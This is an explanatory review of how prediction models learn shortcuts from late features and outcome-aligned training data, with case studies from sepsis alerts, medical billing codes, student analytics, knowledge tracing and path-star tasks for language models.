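Most of this evidence comes from images and synthetic data. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) tested real time series in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, as groundwork for a shortcut detector. They took 40 two-class datasets from the UCR archive, a standard benchmark collection, and trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, on each. They then inserted a single artificial value at the first time point of every positive-class training series and trained the network again, leaving the negative class and the test data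 unchanged.

Judging by the gap between training and test loss, the authors found that at least 24 of the 40 datasets were clearly affected. On GunPoint, a dataset of recorded hand movements, test accuracy fell from 90% to 49%, which is about what a model would score if it put every test series in the class without the spike, assuming classes of similar size. As in Case A of the ten-step example, a missing spike means "negative" during training, and the spike is missing from the whole test set.

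Of the 24 affected datasets, 14 had fewer than 100 training series, but a similar effect occurs on CIFAR-10, a much larger image benchmark. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in each training picture, using the same position and colour for all pictures of a class. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 on unaltered pictures fell from 94.01% to 15.56%, when guessing would give 10%. Compact vision transformers, which use attention, fell from 87–89% to about 18%. Training a network on clean pictures first did not protect it when it was then trained on altered ones.

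The time-series experiment shows that a network can rely on a single value and ignore the rest of a sequence. It does not show that networks are more likely to rely on late values, because the spike was at the first point. The experiment also used ResNet18, which is not recurrent, and gave it each series whole, so it did not test predictions from prefixes.

The position of the spike determines when the shortcut fails. But if a network can also rely on a value at the very start of a sequence, lateness does not explain why the network learns the shortcut. A reliable signal in the first hour of a hospital stay would be in the record for every later prediction, whereas a signal at hour 71 would be missing from every prediction made before then.

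### The last observation in Dynamic-DeepHit

Some architectures may add a preference for late inputs to the general preference for easy ones. Dynamic-DeepHit, for example, treats the latest observation differently from the rest. *DynSurvX* (2026), a paper on explaining survival predictions over time, describes it as a classifier that predicts the time interval in which the event will occur.

In Chen's presentation, a prediction at step m begins with a recurrent network that reads steps 1 to m − 1 and produces a summary h_p after each step p. A small attention network compares each summary with the latest inputs, u^(m), and assigns it a weight a_p. The weights add up to one, and the model uses them to form an average of the history:

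s = a_1 h_1 + a_2 h_2 + … + a_(m−1) h_(m−1)

It then concatenates u^(m) and s and passes the result to the output networks, one for each type of event. These networks produce the probability of each event in each future time interval.

For the patient with appendicitis, the inputs from hour 71 go straight to the output networks. They also influence the attention weights, which set how much each part of the history counts. The pulse at hour 6 has to pass through the recurrent network and the weighted average before it reaches the output networks. If the attention weights are equal, each of the four earlier summaries has a weight of one quarter. With 50 earlier steps, each would have one fiftieth.

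The training loss has three parts:

L = L_likelihood + L_ranking + γ × L_next-step

The likelihood term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. For a patient who died, this is the probability of death in the correct time interval. For a censored patient, it is the probability that no event happened before observation ended. Chen computes this term only at the final step. (*Dynamical Survival Analysis with Controlled Latent States* (2024) gives the same three-part loss, and argues that the original paper was inexact in calling its first term the negative log-likelihood of the data.) The ranking term penalises the model if a patient who died at a given time had a lower predicted risk than patients who were still event-free.

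Only the third term trains the model directly at earlier steps. It trains the recurrent network to predict the next set of measurements, a task that *Review for Dynamic Prediction in Clinical Survival Analysis* (2023) also describes as part of the shared network. To predict the pulse at hour 20, the network has to retain something about the pulse at hour 6. At hour 50, it has to predict the inputs of hour 71, including the field that indicates death. But this term doesn't train the output networks, so they are never trained to turn what the recurrent network has learned into a risk estimate at hour 50. Developers can also set the term's weight, γ, to zero.

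Dynamic-DeepHit's design does not force it to favour late inputs, although the short path for the latest observation and the likelihood at the final step suggest it might. Attention can concentrate on a single earlier step, each summary can carry information from all the steps before it, and the output networks can learn large weights for the history. When the hospital asks for a prediction at hour 6, the pulse at hour 6 is the latest observation and takes the short path. A good prediction then depends on whether the output networks learned to use the pulse even though the late field was beside it in every training example.

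Chen reports no measurement of a preference for late inputs, so the preference remains an inference from the architecture and the loss. Measuring it would require placing the same artificial signal at the first, middle or last step of otherwise identical training sequences and comparing how much the model relies on the signal in each position.

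## Where late features come from in real records

Researchers planted the late feature in some of these experiments, but hospitals and universities create such features through routine work. Staff treat a disease before anyone records it, medical coders add diagnoses after the patient has left, databases store totals for a whole record, and software splits one event into several rows. Here too, developers should delete the input if it would not exist at the time of a real prediction, and otherwise keep it and also train on earlier prefixes.

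### Treatment that starts before the diagnosis

Researchers usually date sepsis from when a patient's record first meets formal criteria. By then, staff have often acted. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used definition.

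When staff act on a suspicion, their orders become late features. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined how such orders affected the first version of Epic's sepsis model. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and looked for four kinds of order: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before that point, and the median blood culture order 46 minutes.

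The Epic model was a logistic regression that produced a new score every 20 minutes. The researchers gave each stay the highest score it had reached before a chosen cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier. They also built a baseline model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders.

| Predictions counted | Epic AUROC | Share of sepsis stays flagged | Share of flagged stays with sepsis | Baseline AUROC |
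|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | – |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 0.60 |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 0.51 |

The 0.87 figure includes predictions made after patients developed sepsis, so it has little bearing on early warning. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is harder to interpret because an earlier cut-off removes data of every kind. Patients with sepsis had a median of 79 laboratory and medication orders on record when they met the criteria, but only 22 at the first of the four orders.

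The baseline helps separate these effects because it never had access to orders. Its AUROC still fell by 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so more than half of the Epic model's fall might have happened even if it had not relied on orders. This is a rough estimate, partly because the nursing scores in the baseline may also reflect staff concern. The remaining 0.06 fits Kamran and colleagues' view that the Epic model depended partly on clinicians' suspicions, as does the effect of each order taken separately. The Epic model's AUROC was 0.53 before blood cultures, which doctors may order when they strongly suspect sepsis, and 0.61 before fluids.

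The scoring method may partly explain an AUROC below 0.5. The median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours, whereas the median patient with sepsis met the criteria after five hours. Many patients without sepsis therefore had much longer to reach a high score.

An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and had published on its benefits for patients. This is compatible with the Michigan results, since an alert could speed up treatment even when staff already suspect sepsis. But alerts from this version often came late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, where the median lead time was zero minutes.

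#### The second version of the Epic model

Epic released a new version in 2022, built from decision trees and tuned to each hospital's data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new version's AUROC barely fell when the researchers ended the evaluation at the first such order. Among the sepsis patients it flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff first showed signs of recognising sepsis. The old version did worse at every site, and the researchers concluded that it did not maintain even moderate performance when measured against clinicians' recognition.

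Wong and colleagues suggest that using antibiotics as an input may have contributed to the old version's poor results. However, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) lists medication administration and procedures among the new version's inputs, so it still has access to treatment data. A model can apparently use such data and still predict reasonably well before treatment starts. Epic changed the type of model and introduced local tuning at the same time, so we can't tell from the comparison which change helped.

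The new results warrant caution for two reasons. The study used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a culture and antibiotics, so untreated patients could not count as cases. The study also excluded patients who met the criteria within the first hour without a blood count, because the new version's scores are unreliable that early. This rule removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

The AUROC also depends on which scores are counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score before sepsis, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction. Wong and colleagues also counted every prediction in one analysis, and found AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.83 for sepsis at any later point in the stay. These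 lower figures are relevant to a hospital that runs the model every 15 minutes, because they reflect its performance at all the times when staff might look at a score.

An antibiotic order exists as soon as a doctor places it, so developers should keep these orders as inputs and also train the model on prefixes that end before the first order. However, a model meant only to find patients whom nobody yet suspects of having sepsis does not need the orders, because all of its useful predictions come before them.

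### Diagnosis codes added after discharge

Ramadan and colleagues studied billing codes that predict death in hospital almost perfectly but that hospitals finalise only after discharge. About 40% of the published models in their review used these codes. They chose the papers by ranking studies that used the MIMIC databases by citations per year and working down the list, so the practice is common in prominent work on a well-documented public dataset. They suspect that it is at least as common in research on private hospital data, but could not check.

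Many of the most informative codes are obviously linked to death. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, and a code for brain death by about 113. Others are less obvious, such as superficial injury to the cornea, which was the 17th most important code in one of the models. The researchers tentatively suggest that when staff take the trouble to document such a minor condition, the patient is probably stable. Deleting only the codes that sound fatal would therefore leave some of the leakage.

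Training on earlier prefixes does not help here, because the codes in MIMIC have no timestamps. A developer who cut a stay at hour 6 would have to attach either all the codes or none. If they attached all of them, the model would already have the code for cardiac arrest when it made its prediction at hour 6, in both training and testing. So it would appear to predict well at every step, and a test on prefixes would not expose the problem.

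Hospitals also flag which coded conditions were present on admission, but coders add these flags after assigning the codes, so the flags don't reliably show which codes are safe to keep. A coder can flag appendicitis as present on admission even if the doctors at hour 6 knew only about the abdominal pain. Ramadan and colleagues consider codes from previous admissions a possible substitute, provided nobody has edited them since.

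Procedure codes have a similar problem. Albu and colleagues warn that the codes' start and end times may look usable, but that hospitals generally enter the codes for billing after the procedure, sometimes at the end of the admission. They also describe how discharge codes can cause problems even when they aren't model inputs. For example, developers might train a model for cardiac patients on cases selected by discharge diagnosis, but on the day of admission the hospital can't yet tell which patients belong to that group.

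The same fact can require different treatment depending on how it entered the record. The billing code for "do not resuscitate" was the most important code in one of the models and the second most important in another, but it should be removed from the inputs. If the hospital also stores the doctor's original order with the time it was entered, that order is a late feature, and a model can use it from that time on.

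### Totals that reveal how long a record lasted

A total summarises a whole record, including the part after the prediction. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer for Student Analytics* (Paz, 2025) gives examples from models that predict which university students will drop out. They include grade averages and credits that extend past the prediction date, and the number of semesters a student completed.

If a degree takes ten semesters, a student who drops out after two has a final total of two semesters, while a graduate has ten. A model given this total can identify most dropouts without using any grades. But nobody knows the total while the student is still enrolled, so the developer should delete that column. The event-graph model was likewise trained without the total length of the intensive-care stay.

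The number of semesters completed so far is a different input, because the university knows it at every prediction time. In a final-only training set, however, it equals the final total, so the model can learn the same length shortcut as on the hospital ward and flag every student at the end of the second semester. Developers can keep the running count if they also train on earlier prefixes, because the training data then includes future graduates with a count of two.

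It can be difficult to tell from a finished table whether a total includes activity from after the prediction date, because the column has the same name either way. Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, studied Open University activity logs with 32,593 records of a student taking a course, 53% of which ended in failure or withdrawal. They describe a warning system that makes its prediction on day 14. If the software adds up each student's clicks over the entire course before applying the 14-day limit, the total still includes later activity. A student who withdraws in week four will then have a low total partly because of the withdrawal.

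Lê and colleagues also built deliberately faulty versions of their system and found that such errors, especially those involving assessments, can inflate apparent early performance. Even their strict version may have used some marks too early. The dataset records when a student submitted an assignment but not when the mark became available, so they assumed it was available at once. If marking took two weeks, a model predicting on day 14 would have used marks that did not exist yet.

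### One event split into several rows

Models of student knowledge predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly, given the answers so far. Many questions require more than one skill. For example, 4 − 2 + 3 involves both addition and subtraction (Badran and Preisach, 2025, *Enhancing Knowledge Tracing through Leakage-Free and Recency-Aware Embeddings*). Because there are far fewer skills than questions, many systems replace each question with one row per skill. The student gives only one answer, so all of a question's rows have the same label, correct or incorrect.

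When the model predicts the second row, the first row already contains the answer. Write r_i and r_j for the labels of an earlier and a later row, H_j for everything before the later row, and Q_ij for the event that both rows come from the same question. If they do, the labels always match, so

P(r_j = r_i | H_j) ≥ P(Q_ij | H_j)

If the model can infer from the history that two rows have a 90% chance of belonging to the same question, copying the earlier label will be right at least 90% of the time. In actual use, the student has not answered the question yet, so there is no earlier label to copy.

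To measure the damage, Badran and Preisach took records of 4,163 students from the tutoring platform ASSISTments and made a second version that replaced each skill with two duplicates. Both versions had the same students, questions and answers. They scored each model under realistic conditions, where it had to make a prediction for every skill in a question without seeing the answer recorded for the others.

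| Model | Original data | Duplicated skills |
|---|---|---|
| DKT, a recurrent network | 0.699 | 0.631 |
| DKT with answers masked | 0.719 | 0.716 |
| AKT, an attention network | 0.733 | 0.636 |
| AKT with answers masked | 0.754 | 0.755 |

Duplicating the skills gave the unmasked models more opportunities to copy, and their realistic performance, measured by AUROC, fell sharply. In a simpler test, which goes through the rows one by one and leaves the earlier answers visible, DKT instead scored higher on the duplicated data than on the original. A developer who used this test to choose between models would tend to prefer the ones that had learned to copy.

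The answer does not yet exist when the system makes its prediction for a question, but it is useful for predicting later questions, so deleting all past answers would be a mistake. In the masked versions, a neutral symbol replaces the answer in every row of a question except the last. This prevents the model from copying the answer within a question while keeping it available for the next one.

This case also shows a limit of prefix training. DKT predicts at every row, so it already learns from many prefixes of each student's history, yet it still learned to copy. Some of those prefixes end between two rows of the same question, with one answer known and the other unknown. Badran and Preisach note in *Addressing Label Leakage in Knowledge Tracing Models* that this never happens in use, where the answers in a question's rows are either all known or all unknown. Developers need to cut training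 sequences at points where a real prediction could take place.

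## Experiments on data aligned to the outcome

Developers who cut records at earlier points must decide where to cut. A common method, which can be called outcome-aligned sampling, is to count back a fixed distance from the outcome. The patient with appendicitis died at hour 72, so a developer who wanted a 24-hour warning would use the data available at hour 48. Staff on the ward could not choose hour 48 this way, because they would not know at the time that the patient had 24 hours left.

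Patients who never have the event need a prediction time too, and developers have to invent one. Some count back from discharge, while others pick a random moment in the stay or use the date of a matched patient.

Outcome-aligned sampling closely resembles final-only training, since both choose the training data by where a record ends. Researchers have measured the effects of outcome-aligned sampling more often, so their studies provide much of the evidence on how well a model trained near the outcome predicts at other times.

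### How common the practice is

In *Assessment of prediction tasks and time window selection in temporal modeling*, Pungitore and Subbian reviewed 92 studies that applied neural networks to hospital records over time. Of these, 43 used only "right alignment", nine used only left alignment, 28 used both and 12 were unclear. But the review defines right alignment as a prediction window of fixed length with an observation window of variable length. A model that runs every hour and predicts sepsis within the next 12 hours fits that definition, even though its windows don't depend on the outcome. So these figures probably overstate the share of studies that counted back from the outcome.

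Lauritsen and colleagues define right alignment more narrowly, as using data up to some point before the event, or up to the end of the stay for patients who did not have the event. They list 19 published models for sepsis or septic shock and class all of them as right-aligned, two in combination with left alignment. Several of the 19 nevertheless made predictions at regular intervals.

Researchers still align data to the outcome. In *Clinically Interpretable Sepsis Early Warning via LLM-Guided Simulation of Temporal Physiological Dynamics*, Nie, Qu and colleagues (2026) considered aligning their data to admission to intensive care, but chose the onset of sepsis because, they said, this better reflects how the disease progresses. They report AUROCs of 0.861 to 0.903 for predictions made between 24 and 4 hours before onset. Their reason is a good one for studying sepsis, but these AUROCs do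 not measure how the model would perform if it ran all day on patients who may never develop sepsis.

### Changing the training data alone

In *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018) used MIMIC-III, the predecessor of the MIMIC-IV database, to test the effect of alignment. One task was to predict death in hospital, using 49,909 adult admissions, 5,244 of which ended in death. Each example summarised the previous 12 hours in 1,222 numbers, such as the lowest, mean and highest glucose level. The model was a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted inputs much as logistic regression does.

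In the first experiment, each admission supplied one example, taken 24 hours before death or discharge. When the training and test data both came from this point, the AUROC was 0.963. The researchers explain that these test cases are easy because a patient about to go home looks much healthier than one about to die. The same model did significantly worse when scoring patients 12 hours after admission.

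They then built two training sets with several examples from each admission, spaced 24 hours apart. One set counted forward from admission, and the other counted back from the end of the stay. Models trained on each set took the same realistic test, in which predictions started 12 hours after admission and continued at regular intervals. The AUROC was 0.882 when training examples were counted from admission and 0.831 when they were counted from the end of the stay.

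The second task was to predict low blood potassium within the next 12 hours. The aligned training set contained examples from 12 hours before each potassium test, while the other contained one example every 12 hours from admission. On the realistic test, the AUROC was 0.740 after training on the aligned set and 0.829 after training on the other.

Both models in each pair had the same test set, so the gaps must come from the training data, but it is less clear which difference between the training sets caused them. In the mortality task, the aligned set included early examples, going all the way back to admission, and was nearly as large as the other, with 476,170 examples against 504,147. If its backward steps began 24 hours before the end, as in the first experiment, it lacked the last day of each stay, which the test set included. The paper does not explain the gap.

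In the potassium task, the aligned training set was less than a quarter of the size of the unaligned one. The labels also differed. When there was no potassium result at the target time, Sherman and colleagues copied the most recent earlier result, both in the unaligned training set and the realistic test. A model trained on copied labels could benefit from learning that the next value tends to repeat the last one. The aligned set contained only results of tests that doctors had ordered, often because they expected a change. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the researchers filled in the labels.

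Training only on early data also lowered performance slightly. A model trained only on data from 12 hours after admission had an AUROC of 0.821 when it made predictions throughout the stay, compared with 0.831 for the aligned model. This suggests that the main problem is the mismatch between the times used in training and those used in practice, whether the training data come from too early or too late in the stay.

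The researchers also found that drawing six random examples from each stay raised the AUROC from 0.882 to 0.900. Without this step, patients with long stays supply most of the training examples. Each patient counted once in the test, by their highest score, so giving patients equal weight in training made it more like the test.

### Confident false negatives

Yuan and colleagues chose a task in which the data change abruptly. Pregnancy leaves clear traces in medical records for about nine months before a birth and none before that. They used 2015 claims from Aetna, a US health insurer, to select 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and 30,000 who did not give birth that year, matched by age and ZIP code. The models received one month of diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions for each woman.

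In the aligned design, this was the month three months before the birth, or before a matched date for women who did not give birth. In the realistic design, it was January for everyone, and the model had to predict who would give birth during the year. The researchers compared three pairings:

| Training data | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned to the birth | Aligned to the birth | Highest AUROC |
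| Aligned to the birth | January | Collapse, largely from false negatives |
| January | January | Intermediate AUROC |

A woman who gave birth in November was not yet pregnant in January. But in the aligned training set, every woman who gave birth was about six months pregnant, so a record without signs of pregnancy nearly always belonged to someone who did not give birth. As in Case A of the ten-step example, the models treated the absence of a late signal as evidence against the event. They classified women who gave birth from October to December as non-cases with high confidence.

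A rough calculation shows how wrong that confidence was. If births were spread evenly over the 11 months, about 8,200 of the 30,000 women who gave birth did so between October and December. Suppose that these women and the 30,000 who did not give birth had no signs of pregnancy in January, while all the others did. A woman without signs would then have a 21% chance of giving birth that year (8,200 out of 38,200). The predictions of the models trained on January data reflected this uncertainty better.

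The study also compared a recurrent network, which received up to 20 events in order, with logistic regression, which received only the woman's age and whether each code had occurred during the month. The recurrent network performed better on the aligned test but worse on the January test. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the improvement on an unrealistic task led to a larger decline on the realistic one.

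A likely reason is that the network learned the sixth month of pregnancy in more detail, including the order of the scans and tests that doctors schedule then. In January, some of the women were about to give birth and others had only just conceived, so the presence of a pregnancy code would still be informative for many of them, but a pattern specific to the sixth month would not. The researchers did not test this explanation.

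The paper presents the experiment as an extreme case, and two features limit how far its result applies elsewhere. The aligned models learned to recognise a birth three months away but had to predict a birth at any time in the year, so the prediction task changed along with the sampling. Half of the women in the January test gave birth, a far higher share than in the general population.

#### Associations that depend on the window

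Outcome-aligned sampling can also distort which inputs appear useful. The international INTERHEART study measured lipoprotein(a), a blood protein, in people who had come to hospital with a heart attack. Yuan and colleagues simulated how each patient's level might have risen beforehand, then sampled those simulated levels at random times. When the level rose gradually, the association with heart attacks was 17% to 64% as strong as INTERHEART reported. It was close to the reported strength only when the level jumped near the start and stayed high.

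The simulation assumed those trajectories, so it cannot give the true strength of the association. But real measurements from 7,128 patients with more than one reading show that the choice of moment matters. Using each patient's lowest or highest value gave an association between 52% and 137% as strong as using a randomly timed reading.

In their other example, a Spanish study asked heart attack patients and healthy people about their olive oil consumption over the past year and found that high consumption appeared to protect against heart attacks. An Italian study that asked about two years found no such effect. The researchers simulated both designs using data from the Nurses' Health Study, which had followed nearly 100,000 people, 3,188 of whom met the criteria for heart attack cases. Simulated studies with a one-year window found the protective effect, but only 41% of those with a two-year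 window found a statistically significant one. The difference in window length alone could therefore have produced the disagreement.

### Four framings of one sepsis dataset

Lauritsen and colleagues used 19,976 admissions to a Danish hospital, 6.25% of which involved sepsis. Every model received blood tests and vital signs from the previous 12 hours. The researchers varied only the prediction times and the resulting labels.

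In the aligned framing, the models made one prediction per admission, 12 hours before the onset of sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, at a point set by a random time. In the sliding-window framing, they made a prediction every six hours about the next 12 hours. In a variant, these predictions started only when a patient had a sign of organ dysfunction. In the last framing, the models made a prediction whenever staff did a routine early-warning assessment. The table gives the AUROC of five algorithms under each framing.

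| Algorithm | Aligned to onset | Every 6 hours | Every 6 hours after organ dysfunction | At staff assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 0.906 | 0.566 | 0.593 | 0.719 |
| Random forest | 0.860 | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.742 |
| LightGBM | 0.815 | 0.624 | 0.665 | 0.774 |
| XGBoost | 0.777 | 0.756 | 0.747 | 0.779 |
| Logistic regression | 0.752 | 0.703 | 0.684 | 0.735 |

Extra trees, which averages many partly random decision trees, was the best of the five algorithms on aligned data, with an AUROC of 0.906, but the worst under every other framing. XGBoost, which builds each tree to correct the errors of the previous ones, was fourth on aligned data but the best under the other framings, where it scored between 0.747 and 0.779. Its AUROC hardly changed. A developer who used the aligned results to choose an algorithm would have picked the wrong one, as would a developer who chose the recurrent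 network for the childbirth task.

The framings also differed in how rare sepsis was among the examples, from one positive for every 15 negatives in the aligned data to one for every 750 with a prediction every six hours. Rarity strongly affects the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over alarm thresholds. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of positives. The best AUPRC fell from 0.466 in the aligned data to 0.007 with six-hourly predictions, but relative to random guessing it fell only from about seven times as good to about five times. The low figure still matters to staff because nearly all alarms would be false.

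The study's main weakness is that the researchers tested each model on data framed the same way as its training data. The 0.906 result could reflect an easier test, different training or both. They never ran an aligned model every six hours, so the table does not show how much performance such a model would lose on a ward.

In the aligned model, high blood oxygen saturation raised the predicted risk of sepsis, while the other three models showed a different relationship. Lauritsen and colleagues call the aligned model's association wrong and suspect that the framing introduced it, but they did not trace the cause.

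A more recent study has the same weakness. Xie, Puttock and colleagues (2026), in *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations*, trained the same transformer on two versions of the records of Kaiser Permanente, a US health-care provider. The AUROC was 0.85 when the inputs came from the two years before an asthma attack or a matched date, and 0.70 when they came from the two years before a randomly chosen asthma visit. The results were almost the same on patients from another region, at 0.85 and 0.71. The aligned model kept its high score because the new test data were also aligned to the outcome. Validation at a second site therefore cannot reveal the problem if researchers prepare the new data in the same way.

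### Earlier data the models never received

In Chen's thought experiment, the model has the early measurements but may ignore them. The models of Sherman and colleagues and Lauritsen and colleagues received only the previous 12 hours of data, and those in the childbirth study received a single month, so none of them had earlier data to ignore. Their failures support only part of Chen's argument, that a model can do badly at moments unlike those in its training.

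A fuller test requires complete records that contain both early measurements and a late feature. *Continuous Predictive Modeling of Clinical Notes and ICD Codes* (Hernandez Caralt, Ng and Rei, 2024) comes close. The task was to predict which billing codes a hospital would assign at the end of a stay, using the notes written so far. The codes here are the outcome, not an input. The late feature is the discharge summary, which describes the whole stay but is not written until the end.

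The LAHST model splits the notes into chunks and makes a prediction after each one, using only that chunk and the ones before it. Memory limits allowed only 16 chunks per stay during training, while a complete stay averaged 48. The researchers trained one version on the last 16 chunks and another on 16 random chunks from the same stay, kept in order. During testing, both versions received all the notes written up to the chosen time. The results are F1 scores from 0 to 100, which combine the share of predicted codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model predicts.

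| Notes available in the test | Trained on the last chunks | Trained on random chunks |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 days | 37.8 | 46.2 |
| First 5 days | 42.5 | 50.9 |
| First 13 days | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| Everything except the discharge summary | 46.3 | 54.3 |
| Everything | 70.2 | 71.1 |

Training on the last chunks lowered performance by about eight points at every early stage but by less than one point at the end. A developer who tested only on complete records would barely have noticed the drop.

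But this experiment did not compare final-only training with prefix training, because both versions learned from a prediction after every chunk and so trained on some prefixes. In long stays, the last 16 chunks also left out the early notes, which brings back the problem of the short window. And the random version saw a different selection of notes on each pass through the data, so some of its advantage may come from variety.

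The same paper also compares LAHST with HTDS, an earlier model whose training is closer to final-only. HTDS takes in previous notes together with the discharge summary but learns to predict the codes only at the end of the stay. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tested a version similar in size to LAHST. With all the notes, HTDS scored 70.7 and LAHST 70.3. With the first two days of notes, HTDS scored 43.6 and LAHST 46.0, and with the first 13 days, HTDS scored 48.6 and LAHST 52.9. Learning only from the end of the stay went with a modest loss of two to four points on the early notes, although the two models also differ in architecture.

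This small loss fits the theory of gradient starvation. A discharge summary is a strong but imperfect input, since even models that had it scored only about 70. The remaining errors still produced gradients, so HTDS could learn from the earlier notes.

PubMedBERT-Hier, another earlier model for coding clinical documents, did much worse without the discharge summary. It scored 67.2 on complete records, 31.7 with two days of notes, and 30.7 with 13 days. HTDS and LAHST, by contrast, both improved with more notes.

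The format of the data, as well as late features, can make a model unreliable on partial records. *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) reports that models trained on full hospital sequences gave highly variable predictions on partial ones. It attributes this to some cuts producing sequences that could never occur, for example by separating a laboratory test from its result. To address this, the researchers fine-tuned the models on randomly cut sequences.

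A decisive experiment would train the same architecture on the same complete records twice, once with a prediction only at the end and once with predictions at every step. None of these studies ran such an experiment.

### When counting back works

Outcome-aligned sampling does not always produce a worse model. In *Cohort Versus Nested Case-Control Design for Prediction Models of Rare Outcomes*, Fan, Azadnajafabad and colleagues (2026) compared seven study designs for predicting cancers of the digestive system in younger people. Two were cohort designs, which follow a defined group of patients forward from a starting date. Five were nested case-control designs, which compare the patients in such a group who develop cancer with matched patients who do not. The researchers tested all the models on a later group of patients that represented the intended use, which makes their comparison fairer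 than those of Lauritsen and Xie.

The design with the highest AUPRC depended on the algorithm. For logistic regression with a penalty that removes weak inputs, it was a cohort design (0.068). For XGBoost and a small neural network, it was a case-control design with time counted back from the diagnosis (0.086 and 0.070, respectively).

The rarity of these cancers may explain part of this result. Only 0.12% to 0.17% of patients in the cohort datasets developed one within two years, or several hundred among hundreds of thousands. In the case-control datasets the share was about 9%, and some algorithms may learn more easily from data with that proportion of cases. However, the AUPRC generally fell when the researchers required a longer lead time, so information from shortly before the diagnosis probably contributed to the results.

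A case-control study of this kind includes a larger share of people with the event than the population does, and it may also select data by counting back from the event. The larger share of cases mainly affects the predicted probabilities. Fan and colleagues found that their uncorrected models greatly overestimated the risk. Recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities to match observed rates, reduced the error and largely preserved how well the models separated patients with and without cancer.

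Guidance on study design often focuses on this first choice. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a checklist for reviewers, accepts nested case-control studies for developing prediction models. It rejects non-nested case-control studies because researchers cannot calculate absolute risks from them. A nested study could still take all of its data from the month before a diagnosis.

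The harm done by the second choice depends on how quickly the inputs change as the event approaches. Yuan and colleagues point out that it does almost no harm if the inputs are fixed, like a person's genes, and little if the window covers the whole period of change. They give the example of Henry Whitehead, a clergyman who investigated a cholera outbreak in 1854 by asking whether victims had drunk from a particular water pump in the days before they died. Cholera develops within five days, so his questions covered the moment of infection. Typhoid can take 30 days to develop, so the same questions would often have missed the moment of infection.

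#### Can a better model solve the problem?

Yuan and colleagues write that temporal bias, their name for the effect of sampling cases unevenly in time, "cannot be solved methodologically". This claim is about modelling. No algorithm can recover what happened at times missing from its data, and in the childbirth study the more sophisticated algorithm did worse. The remedies they recommend change the data instead, and include random lookback times, several windows per person and cohorts with a fixed starting date.

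Developers can use those remedies only if earlier measurements were recorded. INTERHEART measured lipoprotein(a) only once in each heart attack patient, after the attack had begun, so resampling its data cannot show the level a year earlier. Hospital databases usually contain earlier measurements. The appendicitis patient's pulse at hour 6, for example, is still in the record after the patient's death, and a developer can make a training example from it.

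## Related failures in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time, so its output is also a growing sequence. Teacher forcing, the standard way to train such models, can fail to teach the first step of an answer even though it trains the model on every prefix. Verifiers, which judge whether a solution is correct, are closer to the hospital case because developers can train them on finished solutions alone.

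### The path-star graph

In teacher forcing, a model learns to predict each token of a correct answer from the question and the correct tokens before it. When the model is later used, it has only the question and its own earlier output. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a small task in which this difference matters.

The task uses a path-star graph, in which several separate paths lead away from one start node. The prompt lists all the edges in random order, then names the start node and a goal at the end of one path. The model must output the path between them. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three paths:

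4 → 9 → 1 → 3
4 → 8 → 2 → 7
4 → 5 → 10 → 6

If the goal is node 7, the correct answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The easy way to find it is to work backwards. The only edge into 7 comes from 2, and the only edge into 2 comes from 8, which is next to the start. A model that writes from left to right has to do all of this before it writes the first node after the start.

Under teacher forcing, the later nodes require none of this work. When the model predicts 2, it has already been given 4 and 8, the correct start of the answer, and only one edge in the prompt starts at 8. To predict 7, it looks up the edge that starts at 2. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The lookup fails for node 8, because three edges start at 4.

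Once a model has learned the lookup, the later nodes produce almost no loss, so only the first node still trains it to trace paths backwards, and that signal is weak. Bachmann and Nagarajan suppose that the model has to assemble its method from l operations, each chosen from a set C. One wrong operation makes the answer useless, so partial progress does not reduce the loss, and the model may have to search |C|^l combinations, which is 10,000 for four operations chosen from ten candidates. Without the lookup, predicting the later nodes would train parts of the method, since predicting 2 requires only one step back from 7.

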